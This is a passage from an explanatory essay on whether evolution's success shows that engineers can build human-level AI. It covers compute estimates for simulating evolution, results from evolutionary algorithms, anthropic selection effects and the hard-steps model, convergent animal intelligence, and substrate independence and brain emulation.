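The next step is the cost of simulating each neuron, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. The required speed is therefore:

10^25 neurons × operations per neuron per second × 10^9

The table shows the result for the different kinds of model that Shulman and Bostrom mention.

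| Model | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Required operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons modelled together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple individual neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1,200,000 | about 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | about 10^43 to 10^44 |

The range is thus 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give 10^31 to 10^44, but the lower figure doesn't follow from their inputs. For that figure to be right, simulating each neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second.

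The mistake matters for their conclusion that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. By their figures, computing power grew tenfold every 6.7 years, or about 10^15-fold in a century. At that rate, the fastest supercomputer of the time would have gone from 10^16 operations per second to about 10^31, just enough to reach their lower figure. The corrected figure is 10^34, which is a thousand times more than that, so their conclusion holds once the mistake is fixed.

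Fourteen years later, computers are still far below the range. China's LineShine kept first place among the world's supercomputers in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It performs 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, about 220 times as many as the machine Shulman and Bostrom used for comparison. That growth is slightly faster than they assumed. LineShine would still need to be more than a thousand trillion times faster to reach even 10^34.

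Data centres for AI are larger, although they usually work with less precise numbers. In *AI data centers*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, describes Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in the world. Epoch AI projected that from July 2026 it would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *Largest AI Data Center*, also by Epoch AI, rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. Colossus 2 could then perform at most about 2.2 × 10^21 such operations per second, which is still more than four trillion times too slow.

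Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continued, data centres would reach 10^34 operations per second in about 25 years, but adding more of today's chips would not be enough to get there. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre equivalent to about 700,000 H100s has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At that efficiency, 10^34 operations per second would require about 8 × 10^21 watts, roughly 45,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

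AI developers usually measure training by total operations rather than speed. A year at 10^34 operations per second comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in 2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. Repeating evolution at the level of detail that needs the least computation would therefore take about 600 trillion times as much computation as training Grok 4.

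The forecaster Ajeya Cotra reached a similar total, 10^41 operations, in her report on "biological anchors", which used quantities from biology to estimate how much computation human-level AI might need. The agreement only modestly supports either figure, because both count neural activity over the history of animals and leave out nearly everything else.

### What could lower or raise the estimate

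Evolution searches inefficiently. For example, it keeps producing mutations that have reliably proved lethal, and its search isn't guided by the statistical similarities between the effects of some mutations. Engineers could avoid such waste and select only for intelligence, which could plausibly reduce the computation needed by many powers of ten. Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to estimate how many, and said it might be 5, 10 or 25.

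This uncertainty is large enough to change the answer. Saving 25 powers of ten would reduce the lower estimate from 10^34 operations per second to 10^9, which a phone can manage. Saving 5 would reduce the upper estimate from 10^44 to 10^39, which is still far out of reach. For Colossus 2 to do the job in a year, engineers would have to save about 13 powers of ten with the simplest neuron model and about 23 with the most detailed.

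The large number of insects is another reason to think the estimate may be too high. Insects and humans have evolved separately for more than 500 million years, so selection among insects did nothing directly to improve human brains during that time. A simulation that followed only our own ancestors and their close relatives would take far less computation. But engineers starting from a worm wouldn't know which of its descendants to follow.

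Engineers could also save computation by starting the simulation later in evolutionary history, but they would have to design a more complex organism by hand. Hannun suggests starting at the point where the sum of the most advanced organism's complexity and the time evolution still needed to reach human intelligence is smallest. On a curve he drew from his own judgement, that point is the appearance of large multicellular organisms, about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed, or roughly a billion years ago. Starting there would save no computation compared with the billion years of evolution that Shulman and Bostrom already assume.

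The estimate could also be far too low, because it includes the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it, whereas engineers would have to simulate one. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects critics' attempts to add the environment to Cotra's total of 10^41 operations. Ege Erdil's calculation for the whole Earth, based on thermodynamics, raises the total to 10^45. Another critic's figure, for simulating every molecule, is 10^60.

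Engineers probably don't need to simulate nature in full detail. A simulation of an animal finding its way through a maze does not need an accurate model of the molecules in the walls. Shulman and Bostrom argue that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would plausibly work better than a copy of nature. They also suggest that a well-chosen test might measure an organism's competence with far less computation than simulating its brain for a whole lifetime. Using robots would remove the need for a simulated world, but they would have to operate in real time, so important evolutionary developments might take millions of years.

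Whether computers will soon be able to repeat evolution therefore depends almost entirely on how efficient an artificial version could be. The calculation shows that a straightforward simulation is out of reach, but it gives little evidence about whether a more efficient one is feasible. Experiments with artificial evolution can test that more directly.

### What artificial evolution has achieved

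Researchers have run evolutionary algorithms since the 1950s. The algorithms have been useful mainly for optimisation, in which a person defines the problem and the program searches for good settings. John Koza, who established the field of genetic programming, reported that a run of nearly 29 days on a 1,000-node machine produced two patentable inventions.

Programs that write programs have been much less successful. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software*, reviewed the field and found that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. He concluded that all the results researchers described as competitive with human work were optimisations.

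One of Yampolskiy's examples is AI Programmer, a system whose developers had announced that it could generate complete programs. It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and the program also contained leftover random characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took more than six million generations. Yampolskiy admits this is an extreme case, but he considers it representative of much of the field.

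He discusses several possible explanations. Computers may be too slow. He compares this to artificial neural networks, which researchers had studied since the 1940s but which began to outperform people at some tasks only after 2010, largely because of more data and computing power. The simulated environments may also be too simple. Or software may be hard to evolve because no series of small improvements leads from a useless program to a good one.

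The last explanation is especially plausible for ordinary computer code, because small changes break programs more often than they break organisms. Deleting a single bracket can stop a program from running, while most new mutations in a person's DNA have no noticeable effect. Yampolskiy quotes a review that found computer code less robust than genetic code and therefore poorly suited to evolution. Evolution can therefore work well on genomes even if it works badly on code. This is a flaw in his argument that the current explanation of the origin of species would have to be wrong if software could not evolve.

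Evolutionary methods have also contributed little to machine learning. Hannun reported in 2021 that researchers had used them for decades to choose the design and settings of neural networks, with mixed results and little adoption. He thought they might do better if the algorithm's rules, such as how a digital genome determines the finished system, could evolve too. In nature, DNA produces a body through an elaborate process of development. Many evolutionary algorithms instead encode each part of the result directly, which becomes unwieldy as the result becomes more complex.

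More recent systems have had greater success by making the changes less random. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard fast method from 1969 needs when applied repeatedly. But these changes come from a language model trained on a great deal of human code, whereas evolution relied on random mutation. AlphaEvolve is therefore evidence that selection works well when something intelligent proposes the variants.

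These results are weak evidence against the claim that engineers could evolve human-level AI. All the experiments used a minute fraction of the computation in the estimates above, so it is unsurprising that none produced anything like a brain. But the results are evidence against the idea that obvious improvements on natural selection would be enough for artificial evolution to succeed with little computation. Researchers could already choose their own goals and discard hopeless candidates, and they still struggled to evolve short programs.

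### Why today's AI came from a different method

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers trained with gradients rather than evolved. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. During training, a computer measures the error in the network's output and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with new examples.

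Using gradients is much more efficient than random variation. Suppose a network has a billion weights. To find each weight's effect by trial, an engineer would have to change one weight at a time and run the network about a billion times. The gradient gives the same information for all of them with only a few times the computation of a single run. An evolutionary algorithm changes many weights at random, and each trial reveals little beyond how well that variant did overall. But gradients require a problem in which small changes have smooth, measurable effects, so, as Hannun notes, genetic algorithms remain useful for problems with many separate options and nothing in between.

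The success of gradient-based training does not confirm the argument from evolutionary algorithms. The argument is that fast enough computers could produce intelligence by selection, and developers have not tested this prediction at anything like the required scale. They mostly abandoned evolutionary algorithms because gradient-based training was a better method.

The argument from problem difficulty holds up better here because it doesn't depend on a particular method. It predicts that engineers will find some way to solve a problem that blind evolution could solve, and gradient-based training is the kind of shortcut that would support this prediction. Whether or not current systems are close to human-level AI, they acquired wide-ranging abilities with hundreds of trillions of times less computation than the lowest estimate for repeating evolution. As with aircraft, the amount of searching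 evolution did was a poor guide to what engineers would need to get this far.

Forecasts based on biology support the same conclusion. Cotra's report treated her evolutionary estimate as an upper bound and placed human-level AI around the 2050s. In February 2026, the Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors* said this date was no longer plausible and that current opinions ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The forecast combined several biological quantities with assumptions about spending and progress, so the evolutionary estimate alone can't explain its error.

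But if the abilities of trained networks are now people's reason for believing that engineers can build general intelligence, evolution's success adds little support for that belief. Shulman and Bostrom warned about this redundancy. The evolutionary argument mattered most when there was little direct evidence of what engineers could achieve.

Hannun compares gradient-based training to learning within a lifetime, and researchers' gradual improvement of network designs to evolution. Evolution took nearly four billion years, about a billion times as long as a child spends learning. On this view, comparing a single training run with the whole of evolution is misleading, because the run starts with a design that generations of researchers have already improved.

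Training also makes use of what evolution produced, because language models learn from an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people with evolved brains. Developers have therefore shown that they can produce broad abilities efficiently when models have a record of intelligent behaviour to learn from. Evolution had no such record, so this success doesn't establish that engineers could have produced intelligence as efficiently without one.

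## How our own existence biases the evidence from evolution

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Evolution's success on Earth is weaker evidence for this assumption than it seems.

### One planet in 10^1000

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with two hypotheses. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligent beings. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligent beings. Under either hypothesis, anyone who asks how their own intelligence evolved lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

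Most facts about evolution are free of this bias. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats use to find insects in the dark. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably find no animals that had it. They do find some, so it is probably not that hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because anyone looking for an intelligent species already belongs to one, however hard intelligence is to evolve.

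An observation selection effect can hide extreme difficulty in evolving intelligence only if the universe is enormous. Astronomers estimate that the observable part contains roughly 10^22 to 10^24 stars. If nothing existed beyond it and intelligent life evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, there would almost certainly be no intelligent life, so our existence would be strong evidence against odds that low. But the whole universe may be infinite, or so much larger than the observable part that intelligent life would evolve somewhere even at those odds. The inhabitants of that planet could not tell from their existence alone whether intelligent life was common.

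This bias doesn't affect the existence proof, because one case is enough to show that intelligence is possible, however lucky that case was. The bias casts doubt only on the claim that intelligence is easy to find. That claim matters to engineers because a design that evolution finds once in 10^1000 attempts may be far beyond their own search methods too.

### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. Nobody can see into the other rooms. One person, who knows the set-up, discovers that their room is among the first ten. How confident should they be that the coin landed heads?

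Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, the group they count as "observers like me", such as all humans. Before a person learns their room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. A person is therefore 100 times as likely to find themselves in one of those rooms under heads, so finding this out raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

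The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, other things being equal, a person should take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so tails starts out 100 times as likely. Finding oneself in the first ten rooms then favours heads by the same factor, so the odds return to even.

| | Before learning the room number | After learning it is 10 or lower |
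|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | even odds | 100 to 1 for heads |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 100 to 1 for tails | even odds |

A similar example from Shulman makes the idea behind the Self-Indication Assumption easier to accept. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the telephone directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. Supporters of the Self-Indication Assumption think that existing is like getting the call. But people who aren't called still exist and can notice that their phone didn't ring, which isn't true of people God never created. The disagreement over the assumption is mainly about whether this difference matters.

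### From coin tosses to planets

Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely, that intelligence evolves on every suitable planet and that it evolves on only one in a million. Suppose too that the universe is large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere under either hypothesis.

With the Self-Sampling Assumption and a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the odds stay even because all members of that class live on planets where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. With the Self-Indication Assumption, the odds become a million to one in favour of easy evolution, because about a million times as many people would be in this situation if that hypothesis were true.

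The main objection to the Self-Sampling Assumption is that its results depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. In God's Coin Toss, a person could limit the class to people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms. Discovering that they are in one of those rooms would then give them no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads would stay at one half instead of rising to 99%. The choice matters just as much for evolution. If the class included every conscious animal on every planet, human-level observers would make up a far smaller share of it under the one-in-a-million hypothesis. Being human would then be strong evidence for easy evolution, much as it is under the Self-Indication Assumption.

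Treating our own existence as uninformative also raises a difficulty. The physicist Brandon Carter gave the observation of life on Earth a probability of 1 whether life starts easily or not, so on his account it can't favour either hypothesis. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) notes that this argument runs into what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. If a fact has a probability of 1 merely because everyone already knows it, no known fact can ever support a theory. Yet physicists rightly took an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades earlier, as support for Einstein's theory of gravity. Carter's defenders can reply that astronomers could have observed a different orbit, while nobody could have observed their own planet without life.

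The Self-Indication Assumption has the opposite problem: it produces enormous confidence from almost no evidence. If a person starts with even odds between intelligence evolving easily and intelligence evolving on only one in 10^1000 planets, the assumption shifts the odds to 10^1000 to one in favour of easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if biologists then found evidence favouring the difficult hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, this person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not that hard. The assumption also requires anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that we live in one. Some supporters accept these consequences, but many people see them as a reason to reject the assumption.

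The Self-Indication Assumption favours hypotheses with many observers, but only observers who have *our* evidence count. We see a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear and a sky with no sign of anyone else. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, there would be fewer late civilisations like ours, and aliens might have settled Earth before humans could evolve. The assumption therefore fits best with intelligence that takes billions of years to evolve but appears fairly reliably, rather than with the easiest possible evolution. It also favours explanations of the empty sky that apply after intelligence has evolved, such as interstellar travel being practically impossible.

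### Octopuses, crows and elephants

People who prefer the Self-Sampling Assumption need evidence that observation selection could not have guaranteed. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, provides such evidence. Any trait that human intelligence requires must have evolved at least once among our ancestors, or we wouldn't be here. But our existence didn't require it to evolve again in animals that are not our ancestors. If it did evolve again, it probably wasn't extremely hard to evolve.

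Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and its descendants also include earthworms. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The last common ancestor of humans and corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

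These animals make it hard to believe that complex learning or tool use was the step that needed extraordinary luck, at least for evolution that starts from an animal with a simple nervous system. Before learning about them, someone could reasonably have suspected that it was.

Two species could still behave alike because they inherited the same brain circuits from a common ancestor. Biologists have long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited their similar circuits or evolved them independently. In both groups, chains of neurons carry information from the senses into the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. But most of the mammalian cortex has six layers, whereas much of a bird's pallium consists of clusters of neurons. Even if the circuits evolved independently, they are made from parts that both groups inherited, including the same basic kinds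 of neuron.

Those shared parts limit what we can infer from convergence. Octopuses, crows, elephants and people all inherited neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems appear to have evolved only once. (Some biologists think comb jellies, a group of gelatinous sea animals, evolved theirs separately.) The common ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. If a similar feature of early neurons took extraordinary luck to evolve, every clever animal on Earth would have benefited from the same lucky event.

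Other animals' brains may also be a poor starting point for human-level intelligence. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody can turn one into a scientist by making it bigger. If an octopus's brain is similarly limited, the evolution of octopuses is weak evidence of how hard it is for human-level intelligence to evolve.

Finally, human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows. In an exchange with Hanson in Inference (2022), the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver argued that separate continents have already provided a natural experiment. Animals evolved for tens of millions of years on continents that had no human ancestors, and none of them developed anything like human technology. He sees no general evolutionary pressure towards human-like intelligence, and thinks apparent convergence may instead reflect features inherited from common ancestors.

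The absence of other technological species damages the evolutionary argument less than it seems to. The first species to develop technology on a planet will always find that no earlier species did so, and it may then prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and caused many extinctions, possibly including that of the Neanderthals. We should therefore expect to see no rival even if human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from an ape or a crow. And if Lineweaver is right that natural selection rarely rewards such intelligence, it could be rare in nature without being hard to design, and engineers can reward it directly.

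### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983, Carter used the age of the Earth to argue that intelligent life is rare. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly 1.1 billion more years. Intelligence therefore appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's 5.6-billion-year habitable period. Carter found this suspicious, because a star's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and has no obvious connection to how long intelligence takes to evolve.

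Intelligence could typically take far less time to evolve than a planet stays habitable, about the same time, or far more. If it took far less, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it took about the same, the timescales of two unrelated processes would match by coincidence. Carter therefore thought it most likely that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. It would then never appear on most planets, but on the rare exceptions it would have to appear before the planet became uninhabitable, and the inhabitants would see roughly what we see.

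Carter attributed this rarity to hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet's habitable period. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares them to rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Hanson illustrates the surprising timing of hard steps with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. In successful attempts, the two easy locks take about as long as usual. The other three take roughly a fifth to a quarter of an hour each, even though their usual averages range from 1 to 100 hours. About a quarter of an hour is left at the end. Replacing the hardest lock with one that takes a million years on average would make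 success much rarer but would barely change the timing of the successes.

The mathematics is simple. The chance of completing one hard step by time t is roughly proportional to t. For n hard steps that must happen in order, it is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that complete all the steps within a habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is therefore:

(t / T)^n

The difficulty of the steps cancels out of this formula because a harder step reduces the number of planets that finish by time t and the number that finish by time T in the same proportion. With seven hard steps, a share of (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 0.22, of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did.

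| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | about 1 in 3 billion |

Earth's history is compatible with seven hard steps, since a result with a probability of 22% is not surprising, but not with hundreds, because intelligence would then almost always appear just before the planet became uninhabitable. Shulman concluded that there were probably between zero and seven. Carter originally proposed one or two, when he thought Earth would remain habitable for another five billion years. After later research reduced this to about one billion, he raised his estimate to five, or six if life began on Mars. His candidates included the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation.

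The same reasoning limits how many hard steps could have happened recently. Intelligent observers appear soon after the last hard step, so that step may well be recent. The others should be scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years. If there were seven in all, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the other six fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom similarly infer that at most one hard step has happened since that separation. If that is right, evolution did not need a long series of unlikely changes to turn an ape's brain into a human one.

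But the timing doesn't show how hard each step was. A step that takes a hundred billion years on average and one that takes 10^1000 years would leave the same timing record on planets where intelligence evolves. A single hard step could therefore make intelligence as rare as one planet in 10^1000. Limiting the number of hard steps rules out only one way that intelligence could be hard to evolve.

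Some kinds of luck can't be detected from the timing of evolutionary steps. Carter's model assumes that a step that hasn't happened yet can still happen later. In *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, Hanson distinguishes such steps from "try-once" steps, in which a system has only one chance to end up in the right state. Shulman and Bostrom give early nervous systems as a possible example. Suppose the first design to appear always takes over and prevents others from emerging, and few designs can grow into a human-level brain. Most planets would then be stuck with a design that can't. The lucky exceptions would not have taken any longer, so the dates would be no evidence of their luck.

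Carter's model also assumes that evolution never loses a completed step. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend the model to include catastrophes that can undo one. Planets that complete every step are then more likely to have completed the vulnerable ones in quick succession, before a catastrophe could undo them. Carter's model could therefore underestimate the number of hard steps, although Shulman and Bostrom expect the effect to be small at plausible rates of catastrophe.

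### Were there any hard steps?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that there may have been no hard steps. It considers the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason to think these were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

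Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. Evolution may have taken a step several times, with only one lineage surviving. For example, the ancestor of algae and land plants acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have known that photosynthesis in complex cells had a second origin. Alternatively, the first lineage to take a step may have occupied the new niche so thoroughly that no other lineage could follow.

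Mills and colleagues also propose a different explanation for why humans appeared so late. People need air with at least 53–59% of today's level of oxygen, and Earth's atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the planet's history. On this view, intelligence evolved reasonably soon after conditions allowed it, and the long delay was mostly due to geology and to microbes slowly changing the air. Carter had dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly but was held up by something, because he found it hard to think of a reason for such a delay. Mills and colleagues claim only to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it.

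Hanson replied in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?* He granted that any one of the transitions might have had to wait for the right conditions. But the gaps between them are roughly equal, and similar to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would explain this, whereas a series of environmental delays would make it a remarkable coincidence. He also argued that if intelligent life is common, something else has to explain why none of it has visibly spread through space.

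The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues calculate that the longest gap between their five candidates is only two or three times the shortest. Hard steps happen at random times, so the longest of four gaps would be less than three times the shortest only about one time in ten. The regularity may partly reflect how researchers chose their milestones. The match with Earth's remaining lifetime fits the hard-steps model, but it is a single data point.

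Other responses fall between these positions. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds the hundreds of millions of years the planet took to adjust after some of them. This leaves less time to explain by luck, so his model suggests only two or three hard steps. The cosmologist Paul Davies told the magazine Nautilus, in *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), that the case was "far from proven either way".

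According to OIST's *Complex life developed earlier than previously thought* (2025), a study led by the University of Bristol found that complex organisms began to evolve long before the atmosphere contained much oxygen. This makes rising oxygen a less convincing explanation for when complex cells appeared, but it could still explain when humans appeared, because humans need far more oxygen than those cells did.

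Davies also co-wrote a more recent defence of hard steps. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that two transitions were exceptionally difficult, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, but the molecules that interpret the genetic code are themselves built from instructions written in that code, so the two had to develop together. They argue that language posed a similar problem. They present this as a conjecture and back it with a mathematical model. If they are right, language could be the one recent hard step that the timing argument allows.

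Astronomers may eventually be able to test these ideas by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on planets that are old enough. Watson told Nautilus that he expects to find only atmospheres like that of the early Earth, and that the answer should come this century.

The result matters less for AI than for the search for aliens. Engineers don't need to recreate the origin of life, photosynthesis or complex cells, so it makes little difference to them whether those steps took extraordinary luck. They also don't have to wait for oxygen to accumulate. Even if language was a hard step, people already have it and can give it to a machine. The most important question for engineers is whether evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to human brains.

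### How much of the evolutionary argument survives

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, selection effects barely weaken the evolutionary argument. The assumption makes extreme difficulty in evolving intelligence so improbable that no realistic biological evidence could make it plausible again, so someone who accepts the assumption hardly needs evidence from octopuses or fossils. But the argument's support then comes almost entirely from a disputed principle about observers, and someone who rejects that principle has no reason to be as confident in the argument.

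Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with a reference class of intelligent beings, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence that evolving them was easy. The argument has to rely on the details of the evolutionary record, and these give it modest support. Suppose a person begins by giving equal probability to four hypotheses:

- Once simple nervous systems existed, human-level intelligence was fairly easy to evolve.
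- The earliest nervous systems had a rare design that happened to be capable of growing into intelligent brains.
- Extraordinary luck was necessary to get from those nervous systems to animals as clever as crows.
- Extraordinary luck was necessary to get from clever animals to humans.

Convergent evolution all but eliminates the hypothesis that luck was necessary to produce animals as clever as crows, since several lineages reached that level. It doesn't distinguish among the other three hypotheses, so the probability that human-level intelligence was fairly easy to evolve rises from a quarter to a third. The exact numbers depend on the starting probabilities, but the evidence clearly supports the evolutionary argument without being decisive. Shulman and Bostrom similarly described the picture under this assumption as mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the argument.

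The two remaining kinds of luck would cause engineers different problems. If early neurons had a rare and valuable design, researchers can still study it in a worm or a fly. If the lucky step came between clever animals and humans, only human brains contain the result, and they are much harder to study. Engineers could then match the abilities of a crow or a chimpanzee and still be far from matching a person's.

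## From neurons to other materials

Brains are made of living cells, but engineers build nearly all AI on silicon chips. The existence proof applies to chips only if intelligence doesn't depend on the material brains are made of.

### Many cases, one material

Multiple realizability is the idea that the same mental capacity can occur in different materials. Substrate independence is the stronger idea that a capacity depends only on how a system's parts interact, so any material that supports the same interactions will do. For example, an abacus adds with beads, a calculator with transistors and a person with neurons. Not every material is suitable. A calculator could not be made of soup, because nothing in soup stays in place long enough to store a number.

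A brain can't establish either idea, because it is made of only one kind of material. Studying other animals doesn't help much, because their brains also use neurons. Octopus and crow brains are laid out very differently from ours, which suggests only that intelligence doesn't require one particular layout. The evidence for multiple realizability has to come from artificial systems. Chess programs show that at least one capacity people once considered distinctively intelligent can occur in silicon, but they don't show that all the capacities behind general intelligence can.

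A failure to reproduce intelligence in silicon would not prove that intelligence requires neurons. Milinkovic and Aru, in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, call the usual contrast between silicon and neurons misleading, because the two also differ greatly in scale and organisation. They are discussing consciousness, but the same is true of intelligence. If a chip can't do something that a brain can, the reason may be how engineers arranged it rather than its material.

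The best argument for substrate independence is a thought experiment about gradually replacing a person's brain with artificial parts (Chalmers 2014, *Mind Uploading*). Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a tiny device that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before, and so do the person's muscles. The surgeon can then replace the remaining neurons one by one until none are left. The person should still have the same abilities.

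Replacing a neuron with a non-living device works only if the device can do everything the neuron does to its surroundings, including releasing chemicals and passing on electrical signals. Cochlear implants are a modest example. They stimulate the auditory nerve in place of damaged cells in the inner ear, and many people who have them can follow speech. But nobody has replaced the neurons people use to reason.

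### The emulation argument

Besides the evolutionary argument, Chalmers offers one based on whole brain emulation, the simulation of a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour approximately. It runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulated human brain would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

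As a law-governed system of parts, the brain counts as a machine in his sense unless something nonphysical helps to drive it.

Chalmers supports the claim about emulation by claiming that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating those processes is enough to emulate any machine. He adds that science keeps improving our understanding of biological machines, and he sees no limit to this progress.

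The claim that an emulated brain would be AI is nearly true by definition, since Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour alone.

The emulation argument has a major advantage over the evolutionary argument because it doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was. Even if only one planet in 10^1000 produces a human-level brain, the people on that planet can copy it. They wouldn't have to understand it fully, just as someone can copy a page in a language they can't read. The argument depends instead on whether a computer can simulate a brain and how much of the brain it has to simulate.

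### Can a computer simulate any physical process?

In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a precise account of what a person can calculate by following step-by-step rules. The two accounts are equivalent, and the claim that they are correct is now called the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis is about calculation by people following rules, so it implies nothing about physical systems such as storms, stars or brains.

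The physical Church–Turing thesis makes a much bolder claim about nature, that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. The physicist David Deutsch published an influential version in 1985. Some philosophers defend only a narrower claim, that no physical device people could use as a computer can calculate anything a Turing machine can't. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't cover every process in nature, and the emulation argument needs one that covers what brains do.

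The thesis also has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the simulation may use unlimited time and memory. In the strong form, the time and memory it needs must stay manageable as the system grows, which computer scientists usually take to mean that they grow no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

The strong form is probably false for ordinary computers. To describe 300 quantum particles that each have two possible states, an ordinary computer may have to store 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would need only a few hundred quantum bits, so people who defend the strong form today usually mean quantum computers.

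Even the weak form is a conjecture. No mathematician can prove it, because it is a claim about the physical world. A single physical process that no computer could simulate would refute it, but physicists haven't found one. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation has solutions that no computer can calculate, even when a computer can calculate the starting conditions. But those starting conditions are irregular at every scale, and nobody knows of a real wave that starts that way.

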